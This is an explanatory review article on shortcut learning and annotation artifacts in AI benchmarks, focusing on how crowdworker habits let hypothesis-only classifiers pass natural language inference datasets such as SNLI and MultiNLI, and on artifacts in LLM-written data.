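# Shortcut learning, annotation artifacts and the gap between AI benchmarks and the capabilities they stand for

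## What a benchmark measures and how a model can pass it for the wrong reason

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model is a program that learns from examples. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers that people have supplied. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the American military research agency. Researchers had promised DARPA machines that could translate or see, but had not delivered them. In the late 1980s, the agency turned to narrow problems with public data and tested competing systems on data they had not seen.

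Many benchmarks are now named after broad abilities such as language understanding, object recognition or reasoning. Models have repeatedly scored well on them by using features of the data that the makers did not mean to test, such as the wording habits of the people who wrote the questions. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

### From a capability to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, to lay out the steps from a capability to a claim about a model. The intended capability, which is the ability a benchmark's makers say its score measures, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the dataset is the particular set of problems used. The metric is exact match, so an answer counts as correct if it equals the stored one. The last step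 is a claim, for instance that one model reasons better than another.

Each step in building a benchmark narrows the task it is meant to test. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, distinguishes between specifying a task by describing it in words and specifying it by giving examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The description usually relies on an everyday or theoretical notion, such as one sentence following from another. To collect examples, someone has to turn that notion into an instruction a hired worker can carry out, which is roughly to judge whether sentence B could normally describe a situation that sentence A describes well. A model trained on the resulting examples has only those examples to learn the task from.

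When researchers let a benchmark score stand for a capability, they adopt an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure that measures it. This is reasonable, since nobody can observe understanding directly and a field that refused all proxies would have nothing to compare. Problems start when researchers draw conclusions about the capability from the score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) shows how far such claims can exceed the data. ImageNet's creators presented it, a large collection of labelled web photographs, as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and others later cited gains on it as progress towards general-purpose AI.

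The claim that a benchmark measures a capability depends on what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is named after. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

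### What a held-out score can establish

An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, boils the method down to one trick: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. The split is normally random. That makes the test a same-distribution test, one whose items come from the same source as the training items and so share their cues. (The technical literature writes "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.)

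Under certain conditions, a benchmark score predicts how well a model will do on new items from the same source. Let f be the model, x an input and y its stored answer, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be 0 when the model's answer matches y and 1 when it does not. The empirical error is the average of ℓ over the test items. It is used to estimate the expected error, which is the average over everything the source could produce. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is fair if the model is independent of the test items, the items are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A score of 90% then supports a forecast of about 90% on further items from that source. It does not support a forecast for other sources or show how the model arrives at its answers.

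A cue is any feature of an input that helps predict the correct answer. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, has to write a sentence that contradicts "the man is sleeping". The quickest way is to insert "not". The word "not" therefore tends to appear with the label "contradiction" in the dataset, and a random split puts this pattern in both the training and test data.

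Suppose a rule that uses only the cue gives the right answer on 90% of all items. It will be right on about 90% of both the training items and the test items. Collecting ten times as many test items only makes the estimate of its accuracy more precise. If the cue rule and the intended rule agree on every item the source can produce, their expected errors are equal, and no sample from that source, however large, can distinguish them.

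In practice, training runs can produce models that follow different rules but get the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting numbers, among other things. The models scored alike on test data from the same distribution as the training data, but diverged when the researchers deliberately altered the test conditions. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The researchers note that the problem is sometimes worse, because the cue carries information that the intended rule lacks and the highest-scoring model therefore has to use it.

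Large language models are harder to evaluate because they train on enormous scrapes of the web. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, evaluators do not know what a model saw before the test. The test data may no longer come from strictly the same distribution as the training data, but the test still contains its cues, and a model may have learned the same regularities elsewhere.

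### Stars and moons

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the standard test but fails when conditions change, because it is not the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form of the idea and demonstrates it with a small example.

In one experiment, researchers made 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. They then trained a fully connected neural network, a simple design in which each unit of the first layer receives every pixel, to name the shape. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and easily classified new images with the same placement. On 2,000 test images with the shapes scattered over the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, close to the 50%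 expected from guessing. This result would be expected if the network had learned location instead of shape, since a star placed at random lands in a "star" quarter about half the time.

The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article by members of the same group, points out that location and shape were both valid solutions to the training problem. Counting white pixels was valid too, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The people who made the 4,000 images intended shape to be the basis for an answer, but nothing in the images indicates this, so nobody can call a rule a shortcut without first saying what the intended rule was.

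Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possible rules in nested sets. The widest set holds every rule, including useless ones. Inside it lie the rules that fit the training set, and inside those the rules that also pass a same-distribution test. At the centre is the intended rule, which goes on working when conditions change. A shortcut gets as far as passing the same-distribution test and no further. Here is how some rules for the stars and moons fare:

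| Rule | Training images | New images, same placement | Shapes moved anywhere | Shapes resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training image | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

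The group also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and, in this design, averages the results over all positions, so it can't use location. It scored 100% even when the shapes were scattered. But it may not have recognized shape, because counting white pixels would also have scored 100%. Only a test with altered sizes could distinguish those two rules, and altered tests expose only the shortcuts that someone has thought to check for.

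### Overfitting, wrong keys and artifacts

The memorising rule in the table is an example of overfitting, which held-out tests are designed to detect. An overfitted model scores well on its training items and badly on new items from the same source, so comparing the two scores reveals the problem. This comparison can miss a shortcut, because a model that relies on one can score well on both sets of items.

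A shortcut is different from a faulty answer key, in which the stored answer is wrong or is only one of several good ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label, so a model can correctly name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. People can find these faults by checking items one at a time.

Checking examples one at a time cannot reveal an annotation artifact. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used the term in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* for patterns that crowdworkers' choices leave in a dataset. More generally, it means any pattern that comes from how a dataset was written or labelled and gives away the label. They stress that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. "The man is not sleeping" really does contradict "the man is sleeping", but the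 dataset as a whole is lopsided. Schlangen distinguishes between verifying a dataset, which means checking that its answers are right, and validating it, which means arguing that its examples represent the task. A thousand giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass verification and still be a poor test of image description.

### How researchers look for shortcuts

An artifact is visible only in aggregate, so researchers use a second model to detect it. A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each item, such as the answer options without the question. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to choose the part to keep, cut every training and test item down to it, and then train a new model from scratch and test it on these reduced items. In natural language inference, the usual version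 is the hypothesis-only baseline, which gets the second sentence but not the first. Researchers compare its score with the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most frequent answer. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 67% on one well-known dataset, against 34% for the majority class.

A high score from a model that sees only part of the input shows that a model could pass much of the dataset in an unintended way, but not that a model with the whole input does so. A low score doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts, as Feng and colleagues demonstrated by rigging a dataset. They made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model then sees three identical inputs with conflicting answers and can only guess, while a model with the full input can read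 the answer from the premise. A premise-only model would expose this shortcut, so they built another version that splits the label into two code words, one in each sentence. Neither sentence alone reveals the label, but a model that sees both can easily work it out from the code words.

Researchers examine a trained model directly with a challenge set, a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judge one sentence to follow from another whenever the other contains all its words. A model using this rule would correctly conclude that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would wrongly conclude that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". Their challenge set, HANS, has 30,000 items aimed at three rules of this sort, and the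 rules fail on half of them.

### The rats and the painted maze

Animal psychologists call the same problem unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a complex maze, apparently by subtle differences in colour, although a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. After much investigation, the experimenters found that the rats were telling the paints on the walls apart by smell. When the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared.

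The story is thinly sourced. Nicholas Rawlins told it to one member of the group, Felix Wichmann, in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019; The Gradient adds that it happened in an Oxford laboratory. It is only anecdotal evidence about rats, but the same logic applies to benchmarks. Running the maze was the task, colour vision was the intended capability, smell was the cue the rats used instead, and the odour-controlled maze served as a challenge set. The rats had a useful ability, which the experimenters mistook for colour vision.

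Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan to argue that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its score. The rule places the burden of proof on those who claim the ability, but it does not show that the model lacks it, because a shortcut that could explain a score may not have produced it. Geirhos and colleagues also state that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

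Drift is the gap between what a benchmark score rewards and the capability it is meant to measure, whether the gap was there at release or opened later. Recent benchmarks show signs of it too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. BBQ's makers offer it as a measure of social bias, but its accuracy score ranked the models more as reasoning benchmarks did than as other bias benchmarks did. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model. Correlations like these point to a problem but don't identify its cause.

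One fair defence of benchmarks is that model rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, the main designs of the ImageNet years rank in the same order on very different image collections, even though their accuracies change. A ranking may be all an engineer needs to choose between two designs, but it cannot establish that a model has a capability such as understanding text or recognising objects.

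For any benchmark that has come to define a capability, we need to find out how that definition differs from the concept itself. We also need to find out the discovery lag, which is the time from the benchmark's release to the first demonstration that a shortcut can pass it.

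## How crowdworkers' habits revealed the answers in natural language inference

Natural language inference is a good first case because the makers of its main datasets published the exact instructions they gave to crowdworkers. The task is to label a hypothesis as entailment if it follows from a premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport".

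Natural language inference is meant to test whether a model understands sentences. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the task isolates this ability well, because a model doesn't need to solve any other hard problem to succeed at it.

### One caption, three new sentences

Early datasets for the task were too small to train neural networks. SICK, one of the larger ones, had 4,500 training pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was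 definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Because every premise got one sentence per label, the three labels were almost equally common.

This design let workers assume that both sentences described the same scene, because they were writing about a single photograph. Annotators of earlier datasets had no way to settle whether two sentences were about the same thing, and the right label can depend on it. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues also expected free writing to give richer examples than older methods, which edited existing sentences by rule.

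To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the writer's label 91.2% of the time. But these workers judged one pair at a time, so they could not reveal artifacts, which are patterns across many pairs. Bowman and colleagues knew such patterns could arise. They remarked that SICK's partly automatic construction had introduced "some spurious patterns", and they warned their own workers against reusing a sentence for many captions, which a few had done.

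Two years later, the best models were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, and Williams and colleagues built a harder successor, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs. They used the same procedure, with 387 workers writing one hypothesis per label, but took the premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test uses those five, and the "mismatched" test uses the other five to show whether a model also works on unfamiliar kinds of text.

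In hindsight, the problem is visible in the handful of randomly chosen pairs that Williams and colleagues printed. Two of the pairs are contradictions, and both have negated hypotheses: "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" and "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all".

### Scoring 67% without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well such habits predict the answers. Their hypothesis-only model was fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It scored the 67% on SNLI mentioned earlier. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test and 52.3% on the mismatched one, where always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. Two other simple classifiers did about as well.

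The classifier scored only 1.6 points lower on MultiNLI genres it had never seen. The premises had changed, but the same group of workers had written the hypotheses under much the same instructions, so most of the cues carried over. The unseen genres were meant to test how well models generalize, but in these cues they differed little from the training data.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

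PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), who tested the same dataset independently in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found "sleeping" 108 times, with 88% of those, or about 95, in contradictions. If N is the total number of hypotheses, p(word, class) is 95/N, p(word) is 108/N and p(class) is about 1/3. N cancels out, so the ratio is 95 / (108 × 1/3), or 2.64. This means "sleeping" appears in contradictions 2.64 times as often as it would by chance. Its PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.97. An uninformative word has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. With three equally common labels, the ratio cannot exceed 3.

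Rare words distort this measure, because a word that occurs once is always perfectly associated with some label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing it, which favours words that are both common and strongly associated with one label. In the counts from Poliak and colleagues, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, all in contradictions, so its raw ratio is the maximum of 3. With 100 added for each label, its count becomes 152 contradictions out of 352, and the ratio drops to 1.30. "Sleeping" becomes 195 out of 408, a ratio of 1.43, and moves ahead of "Nobody".

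### Where the words came from

Bowman and colleagues gave their workers one worked example, with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The table shows the example's three sample answers next to words that Gururangan and colleagues found typical of each label.

| Label | Sample answer in the SNLI instructions | Typical words in the data | Apparent habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are animals outdoors." | animal, instrument, outdoors, least, some | Replace a specific word with a general one, drop exact numbers |
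| Neutral | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail, purpose or cause |
| Contradiction | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny the scene or swap in an incompatible one |

"Animals" and "outdoors" come from the first sample answer, which also leaves out the number of dogs. The second adds a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses turned out to be a sign of neutral hypotheses. The sample answers also mention a couch, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) later found that 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" in part of SNLI were contradictions.

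Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the example primed the workers. Priming probably explains part of the pattern, but it can't explain the negations, because the sample contradiction contains none. MultiNLI's workers saw different examples for each genre and still used "never", "no" and "nothing". Some habits seem to come from the assignment itself, since negation is the quickest way to write a false sentence. Neither team varied the example while holding everything else fixed, so the only evidence for priming is that the workers' sentences resemble the example.

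The photographs supplied other cues. Captions mostly describe people doing things, and Poliak and colleagues point out that the easiest way to contradict any activity is to say that the person is asleep. Three of the ten contradiction words they list refer to sleeping ("sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps"), and four more are "Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty". "Cat" is a contradiction word because so many of the photographs show dogs. Poliak and colleagues note that nothing in the procedure encouraged workers to look for less obvious sentences. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) identified the same three habits of negating, generalizing and guessing at intentions, and found that every SNLI hypothesis containing the words "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

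The 67% score seems to come from a large number of words and short phrases, most of them uncommon, that give away the label. The five strongest contradiction words in SNLI each appear in only 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for short phrases, with gaps allowed between the words, that point to one label. Sentences containing "tall human" are labelled neutral 99.7% of the time, and those containing "in this picture" are labelled entailment 96.4% of the time. A classifier that saw only telltale single words scored 60.2% on SNLI, and one that saw telltale patterns of up to three words scored 64.4%, close to the 67.2% that fastText scored in their rerun.

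The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median of nine tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), since adding a detail takes words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently made entailments by deleting words from the premise, which contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments but in only 0.2% of the other pairs. A hypothesis-only model cannot use this overlap, but a model that sees both sentences can. The HANS challenge set targets a similar cue.

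### Easy items, Hard items and what the gap means

To test whether models that saw both sentences relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an Easy set of items that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise and a Hard set of the rest. They then trained three leading models of the time on complete pairs and scored them on each set.

| Model | SNLI, full | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, full | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
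|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Easy items make up 67% of SNLI's test set, so DAM's full score should be 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 84.8, which matches the reported 84.7 apart from rounding.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily" on artifacts and owe most of their success to the Easy items. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because Easy items make up 67% of the test. A model equally accurate on Easy and Hard items would get 67% of its correct answers from the Easy ones, and DAM gets about 73%. The 23-point gap in accuracy between the two subsets is better evidence of reliance on artifacts.

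The gap should be interpreted in light of how the Hard set was built, since it contains exactly the items on which the cues misled the fastText classifier. A model that merely reproduced fastText's answers would score 0% on this set, and one that guessed at random would score about 33%. DAM scored 69.4%, about twice the chance rate, which it could hardly have done without using the premise.

Some of the accuracy lost on the Hard set may come from disputed labels, which any model would struggle with, rather than from cues. In 6.8% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues validated, the majority overruled the writer's label. A sentence written to be neutral carries the cues of a neutral sentence, so if the other workers vote for entailment, a hypothesis-only classifier will tend to get the item wrong. Such items would gather in the Hard set, where they could make up as much as a fifth of the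 total.

In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) ran a more direct test. He used the same kind of baseline, a Naive Bayes classifier, which scores each label by multiplying together the probabilities of the words given that label. It scored 63.3% on SNLI from hypotheses alone, and he used its answers to divide the test set into easy and hard items. He then took two neural networks trained on complete pairs and replaced every word of the premise with a symbol for "unknown word". One network processes the two sentences separately, while the other processes the premise and then continues through the hypothesis.

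| Network | Premise | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads sentences separately | shown | 87.8 | 57.8 |
| Reads sentences separately | masked | 66.0 | 33.7 |
| Reads premise, then hypothesis | shown | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Reads premise, then hypothesis | masked | 56.7 | 34.7 |

With the premise masked, both networks fall to chance on the hard items but stay far above it on the easy ones. Showing the premise adds 22 and 33 points on the easy items and 24 and 31 points on the hard ones, so it helps about equally on both, and the gap between them comes from the cues. Tsuchiya's conclusion that on easy items the networks simply predict labels from the hypothesis, without performing inference, is therefore stronger than his results support. The masked scores are also somewhat uncertain, because a premise made up entirely of unknown words is unlike anything in the networks' training data.

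The gap between Easy and Hard items later narrowed in models that had first trained on large amounts of general text, though the inference training data stayed the same. RoBERTa, the best of those Liu and colleagues tested, scored 82.7% on the Hard items that Gururangan and colleagues had selected and 91.7% on the full test. That implies about 96% on the Easy items, a gap of some 13 points, against about 21 for DAM in the same comparison. But the cues still had an effect when Liu and colleagues put together a stricter set, in which every telltale phrase points to the wrong label. One item has the hypothesis "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The word "no" suggests contradiction and "his way" suggests neutral, but the caption entails the hypothesis. RoBERTa got 75.8% of these items right, compared with 98.9% of those where the phrases point to the correct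 label.

### Ten datasets compared

SNLI and MultiNLI were built with the same method, so comparing them cannot show whether that method caused the artifacts. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only model on ten datasets of three kinds. People wrote the hypotheses in the "elicited" datasets and only labelled existing pairs in the "judged" ones. The "recast" datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks. Scores below are for the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they are for the matched development set.

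| Dataset | Kind | Labelled pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority class | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
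| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The model beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. The largest relative gains over the majority-class score, 101% on SNLI and 57% on MultiNLI, came where people had written the hypotheses. The gain was 32% on SPR and 11% or less on the others. This fits the idea that people leave the most clues to the answer when they write hypotheses under instruction. Tsuchiya reached the same view by comparing SNLI with SICK, on which his classifier gained nothing. Both datasets describe scenes from the same photo collection, but SICK's sentences were produced using hand-made rules.

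Poliak and colleagues were more careful and said that the table does not establish dataset construction as the cause. Their caution is justified for two reasons. First, relative gains tend to be larger for datasets with a low majority-class score, and SNLI and MultiNLI have the lowest. Measured by the share of the majority-class baseline's errors that the model eliminates, SPR comes first with 61%, ahead of SNLI with 53% and MultiNLI with 31%. Second, the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. A model may need more examples than SICK or DPR contains to learn which words predict the label.

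The word counts still suggest that the way a dataset is built matters. In MPE, most of the words that Poliak and colleagues list as the best predictors occur with their favoured label only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 81% to 100% for the corresponding words in SNLI. Crowdworkers seem to have left stronger cues in SNLI, however much data a model needs to exploit them.

SPR is an exception because a program generated its hypotheses. The program filled in templates from an existing dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, producing sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The hypothesis-only model still scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that were given both sentences (80.6%). It relied largely on word meanings. It correctly accepted that experts were sentient in some event and rejected the same statement about a campaign,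 but it failed when the subject was an uninformative word such as "Some".

Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call this a flaw, since knowing that campaigns have no feelings is part of understanding language. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on how the task is defined. Some earlier researchers had held that a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable, which excludes facts already known to be true, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Under that definition, a model that ignores the premise isn't doing inference, even if its knowledge is correct.

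In FN+, grammar gives away the labels. A program made the hypotheses by replacing one word of the premise, and bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly marked as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% in a sample of 50 that it had correctly marked as not entailed. This cue came from the program rather than from human habits. But in both SNLI and FN+, hypotheses with different labels were produced in different ways, and each way left its own traces in the text.

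### When a language model writes the hypotheses

If that is right, replacing the crowdworkers with a machine should not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested this in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave the SNLI instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They checked the labels of 300 pairs from each set by hand, and dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with too few of its labels. Then they trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each remaining set, a Naive Bayes model and BERT, a neural network already trained on general text.

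| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with (%) | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only (%) | BERT, hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 92.7 | 64 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 92 | 96 |
| Llama-2 70b | 89.7 | 85 | 91 |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7 | 80 | 86 |

GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels but also the strongest artifacts. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. For example, it contradicted "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" with "Two women are swimming in a pool". Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. A Naive Bayes model using only ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three machine-written sets, but barely beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI. This may be because a single model is more repetitive than the roughly 2,500 people, with different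 habits, who wrote SNLI.

Here too, words from the prompt's example about the two dogs reappeared. "There" signals entailment in GPT-4's data, "catch" signals neutral in Llama's, and "sitting" and "couch" signal contradiction in Mistral's. Language models often copy features of their prompts, so the priming explanation is more plausible for them than it was for people.

GPT-4's habits also overlap with those of the crowdworkers. A BERT classifier trained only on the hypotheses in SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. One possible reason is that SNLI was in GPT-4's training data. Proebsting and Poliak found little word-for-word overlap between the two sets and, in a manual review, no sign of simple paraphrase. That makes copying unlikely, but GPT-4 could still have learned the style from SNLI. They had hoped to test this with models whose training data is public, but those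 models could not write accurate entailments.

These findings concern raw output from 2023 models. Later teams have used newer models and taken precautions. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write the sentences for *SEA-NLI*, a test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures, under rules that closely matched SNLI's known faults. The prompt banned contradictions by simple negation, entailments that swap a specific noun for a general one, and words such as "all" and "never" in neutral and contradicting sentences. Hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words. A pilot still produced words associated with particular labels, including "might" and "perhaps" in neutral sentences, so the team banned those too. They then discarded or rewrote every item that either of two simpler models could solve. Of 23,712 candidates, 492 remained after the first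 round.

Some cues also remained after filtering. Entailments tend to be long in this dataset, whereas in SNLI they tend to be short. A rule based only on length, which labels the longest hypotheses entailments and the shortest neutral, scored 51.0 before filtering on F1, a measure that combines missed answers and false alarms. After filtering, it scored 39.0 on the normal part of the test and 54.0 on the hard part. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the score of 54.0 to the large share of entailments among the hard items.

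They also report a hypothesis-only test in which two large language models scored between 21 and 29, below the 33 expected from guessing, and take this as evidence that the dataset is robust. This test is much weaker than the ones above because they prompted existing models instead of training a classifier on the hypotheses. The models therefore could not learn the dataset's regularities, and a prompted model's score of 25 is not comparable to a trained BERT's 96%.

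The strongest-looking counterexample has a similar problem. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis on checking scientific claims, compares claims and negations that people wrote for the dataset SciFact with others that a program generated. A model trained on the human-written claims without any evidence comfortably beat the majority class, while one trained on the generated claims scored close to chance. But both were tested on SciFact's human-written claims, so the result shows that whatever cues the program left do not work on human writing. It is little help in judging whether the program left any. Proebsting and Poliak's results show how such a test can miss cues. Their BERT classifier trained on Mistral's hypotheses scored 86% on Mistral's own hypotheses but only 51% on SNLI.

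Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built a Hebrew dataset, HEntailment, from existing question-answering, summarization and paraphrase data. An article's summary, for instance, serves as its entailed hypothesis. For neutral pairs, they took a hypothesis from another document on a similar topic, so the same sort of sentence appears under both labels. They made contradictions with small edits, such as changing a name or number. They dropped six of their editing rules, including verb negation, because a classifier that saw only the hypothesis could recognize the edited sentences.

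They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on this dataset and on HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI, using 1,900 examples per label from each so that, unlike in the table of ten datasets, size did not differ. A classifier based on word counts scored 40.7% on the new data and 47.0% on the translated data, where chance is 33.3%. A neural classifier scored 42.4% and 57.8%. Traces of the habits of MultiNLI's English-speaking crowdworkers evidently survived translation. The hypotheses in the new dataset still reveal a little about the labels, but much less, which supports the view that how a dataset is made matters in its own right.

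## How a cue in the data becomes a rule in the model

A pattern that predicts the labels in a dataset does not necessarily affect a model trained on that dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained two neural networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on MultiNLI and tested whether they relied on ten patterns that predict its labels. To do this, the researchers used a language model to rewrite sentence pairs, removing a pattern without changing the correct label. If a network relied on the pattern, it should then give the associated label a lower probability. By this test, BERT relied on nine patterns and RoBERTa on six. These counts may be somewhat high because one edit often removed several patterns.

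In one of the strong patterns, the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Neither network relied on this pattern, so whether a network learns to rely on a cue must depend on more than the cue's strength.

### Why counterexamples carry little weight

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, across the training examples. It can reinforce any rule that lowers this average, including rules nobody intended. Errors on a rare kind of example barely change the average, so training does little to correct a rule that fails only on those examples.

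McCoy and colleagues counted how often this could happen in MultiNLI. They examined three rules of the form "a premise entails this kind of hypothesis."

| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that is | Example where the rule is wrong | Cases that fit | Cases that contradict | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| built only from words in the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
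| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

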